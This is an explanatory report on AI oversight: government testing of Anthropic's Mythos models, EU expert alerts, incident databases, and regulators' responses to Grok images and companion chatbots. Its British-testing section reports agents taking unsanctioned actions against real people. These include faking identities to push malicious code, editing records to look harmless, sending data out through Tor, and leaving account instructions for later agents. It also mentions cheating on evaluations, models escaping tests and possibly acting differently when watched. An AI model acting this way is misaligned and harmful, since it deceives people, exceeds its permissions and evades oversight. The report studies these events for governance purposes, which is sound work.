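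### How governments responded to Mythos

Large companies with early access to Mythos warned US officials that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, according to Lawfare. In early May, Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) reported that the EU was in contact with Anthropic about having the region's banks tested for weaknesses.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to submit models for 30 days of government testing before general release. Officials had reportedly planned 90 days but shortened the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. Outsiders therefore can't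 tell whether a particular model is covered.

The government then took a much stronger step on about 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use. Officials issued an export-control directive over a suspected way around the model's safeguards. Lawfare describes the result as a worldwide government ban on Mythos, but RUSI reports more precisely that Anthropic suspended access for all customers because partial compliance would have been difficult.

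CAISI's head held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. But it was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June.

It is unclear what triggered the directive. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that on 22 June OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos, with far less political reaction. This suggests uneven treatment, but officials also restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month. No published test result explains why one model needed an emergency order and OpenAI's cybersecurity model did not.

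Governments had eight weeks between the announcement of Mythos and the executive order largely because Anthropic chose to hold the model back. The voluntary testing framework meant to replace such improvisation is hard to assess. The White House finalised it on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

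### The incident during British testing

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing acted against real people on the internet. This incident is separate from the four incidents Anthropic found in its own cybersecurity tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one cyber challenge that staff ran 122 times on seven models. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

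In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent researched the maintainers of an open-source project on GitHub, proposed a malicious change to its code, and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

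The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The security team caught the problem through general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran.

AISI gave several causes for the behaviour. The agents pursued a hard goal persistently, and nobody had told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents in other runs had what they needed and still broke the rules.

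Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. So 21% may overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour by itself.

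AISI was slow to recognise the danger. On 21 July it reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and the same day OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the attack on Hugging Face. Four days later, AISI's agents still had open internet access in this test, although AISI says it used finer network controls in all its others. It acknowledges that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. AISI had little time to redesign the test in those four days, but it could have suspended it.

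In response, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

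The incident also gave AISI a new behavior to test for. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they behaved differently when they detected a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

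### How a dangerous model can pass through testing

A company can choose not to submit a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access, although it gave access to similar American organisations. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. The model had the strongest cyber abilities of any Anthropic had released, according to the company's *System Card* (2026).

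AISI could still test Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, once it was on general sale. But those safeguards would block many of the requests in a cyber test, and the public would already be using the model. Access might not have helped AISI much in assessing the most dangerous abilities, because its highest-risk cyber tests were still on hold. The lack of access left a gap in coverage, but nobody has yet shown that AISI would have found anything Anthropic had overlooked.

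Time also limits testing. AISI estimated in 2024 that a model going through all three tiers would need two to four weeks for the first two and several more for the third. If "several" means three, the total is five to seven weeks, longer than the 30 days in the American order. Testers working to that deadline would then have to skip tiers or run them in parallel, and would be most likely to run out of time on the models that most need the third tier.

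Testing a model only a few times can also miss a real ability. If a model can complete an attack 10% of the time, the chance that it fails all ten attempts in a test is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A criminal with a larger budget could keep trying until an attack worked.

Test results can also understate what a model will do later with better tools or more computing power. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. It failed "Cooling Tower" in April, but *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version AISI tested in May completed it in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten.

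AISI's own forecasts have become outdated almost as quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Retesting a model after release is therefore about as important as testing it beforehand.

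Testers also find mainly the problems they test for. The July challenge measured whether agents could break into a simulated network, and its score would not have shown that an agent was deceiving a stranger on GitHub. AISI had separate tests for some kinds of misbehaviour, but it had never seen an agent target real people in this way. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyber abilities, so its results don't show whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

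Developers may also use a model internally for months before release, or never release it. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but an agreement to test models before release does not clearly cover a model that the company does not plan to release. OpenAI's internal research model was the main one involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that oversight should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment and continuous monitoring. An outside institute would need lasting access to the company's systems to do that, which is much more than temporary access to the model.

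### Advice without the power to give orders

AISI has never claimed that passing its tests makes a model safe. It wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for certification, but that its tests could help developers improve their safeguards and help governments prepare. The Mythos Preview evaluation succeeded by that standard, since it gave ministers and companies an independent measurement within weeks of the announcement.

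One argument for keeping testers separate from enforcement is that a company may be more willing to switch off its safeguards for a research partner than for an authority that could use the results to ban the model. But a company can withdraw voluntary cooperation, as Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 shows. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access.

CAISI depends on goodwill from the White House as well as from companies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews after the June order. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the pause was either short or did not apply to Chinese models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns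 about its independence. Transformer supports a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would establish the centre in law and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

Publication matters more for an institute that can't give orders than for a regulator that can, because such an institute depends on others to act on its findings. AISI's report on Mythos Preview gave companies a reason to improve their defences whether or not ministers did anything. If CAISI found a similar danger in an unreleased American model and only the White House saw the result, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had acted on it.

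## Expert alerts, incident databases and horizon scanning

A model can be dangerous even if it uses too little compute to cross a threshold, causes no incident that its developer must report and does nothing alarming in a government test. To catch such cases, oversight bodies listen to outside experts, consult public databases of AI incidents and scan for developments that may matter later.

### When the EU's scientific panel can raise an alert

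The AI Act's scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who advise the AI Office. Its most formal tool is the qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send one if it has "reason to suspect" either of two things:

- A general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- A general-purpose model meets the Act's conditions for a systemic-risk model.

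In the alert, the panel must name a contact at the model's provider, describe the facts and explain its reasons. It may include information it gathered itself.

Neither ground requires harm to have occurred, so an alert could cover a near miss or an ongoing condition, both of which incident reports mostly leave out. But an alert has to concern a particular model with a known provider. It would be poorly suited to a harm spread across several companies' chatbots, and even less suited to a modified model that someone has posted anonymously.

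The voting rules come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). They set a different bar for each thing the panel might want to do:

| Step | Members needed, out of 60 | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing and publish its conclusions | 3 | The panel's chair |
| Ask for a company's documents | 20 | The AI Office |
| Send a qualified alert | 31 | Nobody, but the AI Office may close it |

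An alert needs a majority of all members, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. If 45 members voted, the 31 votes needed would be 69% of them. The panel's own rules could reduce this effect by allowing a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object.

The regulation requires a majority because of the consequences that an alert may have for a provider. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had also recommended a simple majority. But an alert by itself only makes the AI Office look at the matter and decide. A false alarm at that stage takes some staff time, so the cost rule for triage supports a lower threshold. The best argument for the majority is that a small office could not cope with 60 experts each sending alerts, but requiring ten signatures would solve most of that problem.

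Getting evidence is a bigger problem for the panel than getting enough votes. If the AI Office does obtain a company's documents for the panel, only the member leading the task and up to two contributors may see them. At least 28 of the 31 members voting for an alert would then be relying on their colleagues' judgement. Members may start work on an alert without a request from the AI Office, but the regulation doesn't provide pay for it.

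### What the AI Office does with an alert

The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel has answered. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the office can then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

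If the office decides against all of these, it must close the alert. The regulation has no category for alerts worth watching, although the panel could send a new alert later. The regulation also doesn't require the office to give reasons for closing an alert, which is odd because the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents.

No public record shows that the panel has ever issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work so far and mentions no alerts. The panel could have issued one without publishing it, because the regulation's list of what the panel's secretariat must publish includes opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts.

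The panel has influenced enforcement anyway. It held a special meeting on 9 October with the Commission's Henna Virkkunen and has since contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment and what they changed as a result. Press accounts had left unclear whether the questions about the break-ins were part of the first requests in August. This suggests they were separate.

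### The ten months without a panel

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. The Commission believed the AI Office could act on an alert even with few formal powers, and saw this as important for persuading companies to adopt the voluntary code of practice.

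The plan was already late when Bertuzzi described it in July 2025. The European Commission had published *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) only on 16 June, and applications stayed open until 14 September, six weeks into the gap. The Commission announced the members in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) on 1 June 2026, 260 days after applications closed and 303 days into the 365-day gap. The selection rules may have slowed the process, since the Commission had to look for at least one suitable expert from each of 30 countries and take no more than three from any one.

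Several things partly filled the gap:

- In late 2025 the Commission hired METR, the testing company EquiStamp and the research group Epoch AI to support its work on loss of control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). The work included building tools to help officials judge the risk from powerful models.
- The AI Office had more than 40 people in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave this figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
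- Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model.

So the Commission had some expertise and some cooperation from companies, but neither the contractors nor any independent experts had a formal right to make it consider a risk. Companies could still refuse to answer questions.

The gap was poor preparation, but on the public evidence it does not meet the test for a documented miss. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly during the gap, so nobody needed a panel to notice it. OpenAI's agents also took over the German wiki in that period, but apparently no authority noticed at the time, so a panel would probably have had nothing to raise an alert about. Even with an alert, the AI Office would not have had enforcement powers before August 2026.

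The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German* (2026) quotes a spokesman mentioning on 7 September that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident. OpenAI therefore filed the report within two days of publicly confirming the takeover, though possibly only after journalists had found out.

### Where incident databases get their cases

Two public databases collect AI incidents worldwide, and both rely heavily on news coverage. The AI Incident Database is crowdsourced, and by October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents, backed by 5,300 reports. The other is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

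The databases matter partly because most governments have little of their own to offer. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Fewer than 30% of them, or seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. (Ó hÉigeartaigh also chairs the EU's scientific panel.)

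The OECD monitor publishes AI-generated summaries of news coverage and labels each as an incident, in which harm occurred, or a hazard, in which it plausibly could. The OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026), an entry from August, summarises officials' warning that some models had escaped from their tests. It is labelled a hazard because the article concerned "plausible future risks" and mentioned no actual incidents, although the Hugging Face break-in had happened the month before. The label may be a fair reading of that article, but anyone counting incidents would need to know that it classifies what a journalist wrote.

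### Why a count of incidents does not measure risk

As Mengesha and colleagues pointed out, raw counts mix together three things, which multiply:

$$\text{reports} = \text{uses} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms reported}$$

Suppose people use a system 10 million times in a year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and 5% of the harms reach the database. That gives 1,000 harms and 50 reports. The next year, use grows to 30 million, the developer halves the risk to one in 20,000, and greater press interest raises the reported share to 10%. That gives 1,500 harms and 150 reports. Reports have tripled, although each use is half as dangerous. Total harm, which a regulator should also care about, has risen by 50%.

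Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how much this matters by comparing the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars with California's official records. The state requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Sean McGregor, who created the database, co-wrote the paper, which makes a result unflattering to the database more believable.

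The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for delays in press coverage didn't raise the correlation much. Abraham and colleagues also used each record to sort the months into phases of risk. The results agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper reports 85 months of overlap but gives dates that span only 74. The database also had no entries for more than half of the overlapping months, while companies were reporting collisions to the state.

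The evidence that incidents per mile fell is weaker than Abraham and colleagues suggest. They write that the rate fell and that growth in driving explains why the raw count stayed flat. But the decline was not statistically significant ($p = 0.27$), so the data are also compatible with no change in risk.

### Phases instead of counts

Public-health agencies face the same problem with infectious diseases, because they never see every case. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments often acted on a judgement about which phase an outbreak had reached. Abraham and colleagues propose doing the same for each type of AI harm, with six phases:

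| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has looked |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents, at a low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady high rate that nothing has reduced |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them fewer and milder |
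| Rare, mitigated | Few, mild incidents under working controls |

The method first corrects incident dates for reporting delays, then divides the number of incidents by an estimate of the technology's use and adjusts for media attention. Experts on the technology then decide which phase applies, using the statistics as one input. Because the phases include steady harms, the method can also cover ongoing conditions.

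There is little evidence that experts can do this. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues read the database's entries and picked out Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal. They concede that these events changed how many cars were on the road, which tells us little about how dangerous each car was. The test was also not blind, because they had already compared the database with the state's records. They left out Teslas because a human supervises them, which excluded the Autopilot crashes in which NHTSA eventually found a defect.

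The paper's second case, deepfakes, has no official record to check the results against. The paper analyses 296 incidents and estimates use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub. After the adjustments, risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, whereas the raw count surged only in 2023. A year's warning would be valuable, but this rise was identified in hindsight. The paper links it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, after the rise had begun.

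Choosing the phase also required some judgment. Under the paper's numerical rules, deepfakes were in the "endemic, mitigated" phase, but Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic, unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. Their choice may well be right, but an agency that ranked its work by phase would treat the two phases very differently.

### Horizon scanning in London, The Hague and Brussels

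Incident databases record harms that news outlets have reported. In horizon scanning, an oversight body searches for developments before they cause trouble, and its own staff usually decide which ones merit attention.

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, publishes *Tech Horizons* reports on technologies that it expects to affect privacy within a few years. It published the first in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The four main topics were consumer health technology, connected devices, immersive technology and decentralised finance. Within four months, Italy's privacy authority had blocked ChatGPT. A report takes months to prepare, and the British regulator was already publishing guidance on AI, but generative AI was not a main topic even though image generators had been popular since the summer.

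The Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the country's oversight of algorithms, reports on AI risks about twice a year, drawing on incidents, research and sometimes its own testing. For the February 2025 edition, staff tested nine chatbot apps that offered friendship or mental health support and found that the apps could respond harmfully to people in crisis. A database built from media reports could not have supplied this evidence. The report came out six months before a widely reported lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a teenager's suicide. Italy had given an earlier official warning when it restricted the companion app Replika two years before the Dutch report.

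The AI Office has started something similar. In November 2026 it presented a "stocktaking" of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The stocktaking covered AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Automated research is a good subject for a scan because it may change how fast risks grow without causing any incident that a company would have to report.

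### Whether a scan leads to action

A horizon scan can look prescient by luck. Suppose a regulator picks 8 of 40 plausible technologies at random, and five of the 40 later cause serious problems. The regulator has about a 69% chance of having picked at least one of the five, which it can then present as a success. To judge a scan fairly, outsiders would need the full list of candidates, including any the staff dropped, and a record of which later decisions relied on the scan.

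The EU's scientific panel provides the clearest link between expert warnings and action. According to the European Commission, the panel's October meeting discussed loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves and whether people can still monitor new models. The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about loss of control. Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, says it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has not described any questions about self-improvement. The panel met after the break-ins, so on loss of control it helped the office investigate a known problem. Its discussion of monitoring is a better example of horizon scanning.

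Databases can also have quick effects, though mainly on the press. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Because the database gets its cases from the media, such coverage can lead to more reports even if the amount of fraud hasn't changed.

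A correct warning helps only if someone can act on it. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended its tests, and regulators knew which company to contact. Thousands of people had copied the deepfake tools, so no company could recall them. Abraham and colleagues associate only one measure, a TikTok policy of August 2020, with a clear fall in deepfake risk. They found no such benefit from later international declarations and laws. Few incidents were recorded in 2020, so the evidence for the fall is limited. Still, a platform that can remove videos would plausibly have more effect than a declaration that nobody in particular has to carry out.

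## How regulators with wide discretion choose their cases

Consumer protection, privacy, online safety and financial regulators already have powers over most companies that sell AI to the public. Few of their laws contain a compute threshold or a list of reportable AI incidents, so officials have to choose which harms to investigate.

### The published criteria

Three British regulators publish the factors they consider when choosing cases. Ofcom lists its factors in its Online Safety Enforcement Guidance, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) set out its own in a 2018 Regulatory Action Policy. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, revised its prioritisation principles in 2023. The FTC has no equally short list, so the table gives its governing statute's tests for bringing a case.

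| | Ofcom | ICO | CMA | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Risk of harm, or seriousness of the conduct | Seriousness, number of people, sensitivity of the data | Likely benefit of acting | For unfair practices, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid |
| Strategic fit | Strategic significance | Whether the issue is new or repeated, and whether action would deter others or settle a dispute | Fit with its objectives and strategy | Whether a case would be in the public interest |
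| Chance of success | Risks of enforcement | Not a separate criterion | Risk | "Reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law |
| Cost | Staff and other resources | Cost of reducing the harm | Whether it has the right capacity | No published test |
| Alternatives | Other tools, such as warning letters | Whether another authority is already acting | Whether it is the best-placed body | No published test |

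None of the three British regulators publishes weights for its criteria, so outsiders can't work out why a particular case lost.

Ministers can also change what counts as a good strategic fit. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, a template letter to regulators dated 28 January, Kendall and Kyle (2026) wrote that "driving economic growth is a top priority for the government". This gives officials a reason to prefer guidance to fines, although it is not an instruction to drop cases. In its reply, the ICO listed its areas of focus as a code of practice on AI, guidance on AI agents, and help for consumers.

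The criterion of whether another body is better placed to act prevents duplicate investigations. But when a harm is new, several regulators may each have part of the necessary powers, and each can reasonably conclude that another is better placed. Computing's *How many regulators does it take to tackle deepfake pornography?* describes the division of work between Ofcom and the ICO over xAI's chatbot Grok as confusing.

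### Why a new harm scores badly

Suppose a regulator has to choose between a case about a familiar harm and a case about a new AI harm that is twice as serious. No court has ruled on the new harm, so the second case is less likely to succeed and takes longer to prepare.

| | Familiar harm | New AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented if the case succeeds | 10 units | 20 units |
| Chance of success | 80% | 30% |
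| Expected harm prevented | 8 units | 6 units |
| Staff time | 6 months | 12 months |
| Expected harm prevented per staff-month | 1.3 units | 0.5 units |

The familiar case has a much higher expected benefit per staff-month. But a first ruling can make other companies change their behaviour, whereas they learn little from another ruling on a familiar harm. If winning the new case led just two other companies to fix the same problem, success would prevent 60 units of harm instead of 20. The new case's expected benefit would rise to 1.5 units per staff-month, more than the familiar case's. A regulator can count this effect on other companies under strategic fit, but it is much harder to estimate than staff time.

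Ofcom's record suggests that it tends to act first on breaches it can prove. In January 2026 it listed six fines under the Online Safety Act, including one against an AI "nudification" site, which makes clothed people in photographs look naked, for failing to check users' ages. An investigator can prove that by visiting the site, whereas a case about the images would require evidence of what the site produced and who shared it. The same month Ofcom opened a case against Joi.com, a companion chatbot service, again over age checks. The law firm Katten, in *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, saw the Joi.com and Grok cases as a shift in Ofcom's focus towards AI. That is probably right, but only the Grok case tested much new law.

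New harms can also look small because victims don't know about them. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, and criticised EU rules for relying on victims to find and report the images. The figure of 50 may be too high, because it includes old search results for pages that may never have held such an image. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were live on the sites, and a regulator that waited for complaints might have heard from none of them.

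### The Grok timeline

The sexualised images made with Grok are the best-documented test of these criteria. Users of the social network X could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person, and Grok would post the result publicly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Journalists report that Grok removes women's clothes in photographs on X |
| August 2025 | xAI launches a "spicy" mode for images and video; US consumer groups ask the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate |
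| Late December 2025 | Requests to undress people surge |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January |
| 5–6 January | A researcher counts about 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| 7 January | The ICO contacts X and xAI |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
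| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 3 February | The ICO opens investigations of X and xAI |
| 6 February | Creating an intimate image of someone without consent becomes a crime in England and Wales |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission announces an inquiry |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation |
| Early December | An EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect |

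Press and campaigners' accounts sometimes confuse the figures. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, estimated from a 24-hour analysis of Grok's posts that it produced 6,700 images an hour that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying", so some may have been legal. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives 6,700 as the total for the whole day, which would make the problem 24 times smaller. The hourly figure is almost certainly right, because The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) compares it with the other five leading sites, which averaged 79 an hour.

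Oh's figure is sometimes wrongly credited to the research group AI Forensics, which measured something else. The group's *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers 20,000 Grok images made between 25 December and 1 January. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them. A Google model classified 2% as showing someone aged 18 or younger, a category that includes 18-year-old adults.

### What caused the delays

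Once the images became a scandal, Ofcom went from first contact to a formal investigation in only seven days (Ofcom, 2026). The ICO took 27 days. The longer delays came before January and after the investigations opened, and they had different causes.

Ofcom could not pursue some of the worst material because the law did not cover it. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. In a February statement, Ofcom (2026) said that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with one another, searches several websites or databases, or can generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, an image it makes without searching the internet is covered only if the image is pornographic or users can share it with one another on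 the service.

Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled the images on its network, but not how the standalone Grok service created illegal ones. It was still considering a case against xAI over age checks. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, said it takes "more than a superficial understanding" of the Act to see why Ofcom treated the two companies differently.

The government already knew about this gap. Ofcom had described the Act's limits on chatbots in an open letter in November 2024, and on 3 December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that ministers would look at how to regulate chatbots. When Ofcom opened its case in January, Kendall wrote that the government had "already identified that not all chatbots are covered", according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

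Another delay resulted from ministers' priorities rather than a gap in the law. In June 2025, Parliament made it a crime to create intimate images without consent. Ministers only had to set a date for the offence to come into force, but they didn't bring it in until February 2026, after the surge.

Priorities also explain much of what regulators did in 2025. Ofcom's powers over illegal content on X had applied since March of that year, and X had to update its risk assessment before any significant change to the service. There is no public sign that Ofcom asked X about Grok's image tools before 5 January. The Irish regulator opened an inquiry into Grok in April 2025, but it concerned the use of people's posts to train the model, a more familiar privacy question.

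The European Commission had a clearer warning. In March 2024, it had asked X and other large services about deepfakes and other risks of generative AI. The Digital Services Act also requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. X might dispute that, but an official who knew X had a chatbot could have spotted the omission without special expertise.

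The cost rule would have justified a letter in the summer asking X for its updated risk assessment. Expecting regulators to have opened full investigations then would be unfair, because the earlier reports described far fewer images and Ofcom had more than 90 platforms under investigation by January.

The FTC's failure to act publicly is the closest thing to a documented miss. It had a written warning in August 2025, and events in January 2026 showed that the warning mattered. The FTC usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have made private enquiries. It couldn't yet enforce a new federal duty to remove such images within 48 hours, which began in May 2026, but it could already use its power over unfair practices. On 19 January, Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) still described "limited government intervention" in the United States.

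Lack of evidence explains very little of the delay in opening cases. Grok posted its images publicly, so researchers could count them within days. Their estimates varied widely, but even the lowest was enough to justify questions. The AI-detection company Copyleaks counted about one non-consensual image a minute on 31 December, or 60 an hour, and Oh's figure six days later was more than a hundred times higher. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated Vergnolle's figure of "at least" 23,000 images of child abuse from a sample.

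Evidence matters more in proving a breach. Ofcom has to show that X's risk assessment or safeguards were inadequate, and it must let X respond before a final decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even provisional findings. It had discovered that some accounts could get past X's age checks for pornography, a problem unrelated to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography so that it could make faster progress on illegal content. Narrowing the case was sensible but late. The Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December.

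The number of images had dropped long before that. The share that AI Forensics measured fell below 10% by 13–14 January, and X announced new restrictions at about the same time. By then Ofcom had opened its case, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the service, and The New York Times (2026) had reported investigations by governments including those of Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States. Nobody can tell which of these made X act, but the timing suggests that opening a case can be useful even if the final decision takes years.

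### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are apps that hold long personal conversations with a user, often in the role of a friend or romantic partner. Regulators found the apps' harms harder to see than Grok's images because the conversations are private.

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after long exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company that October. In January 2025 advocacy groups complained to the FTC about the marketing of the companion app Replika. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025.

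On 11 September 2025, 16 days after the Raine lawsuit, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children who used them. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law.

That makes the delay hard to excuse. The FTC already had the legal power to ask questions under section 6(b). It didn't need to prove that a chatbot had contributed to a suicide, which might have been difficult because suicide usually has several causes. It could have sent the same orders almost 11 months earlier, when Setzer's mother sued. The agency acted late mainly because of its priorities. Nobody can say whether an earlier inquiry would have prevented any later death.

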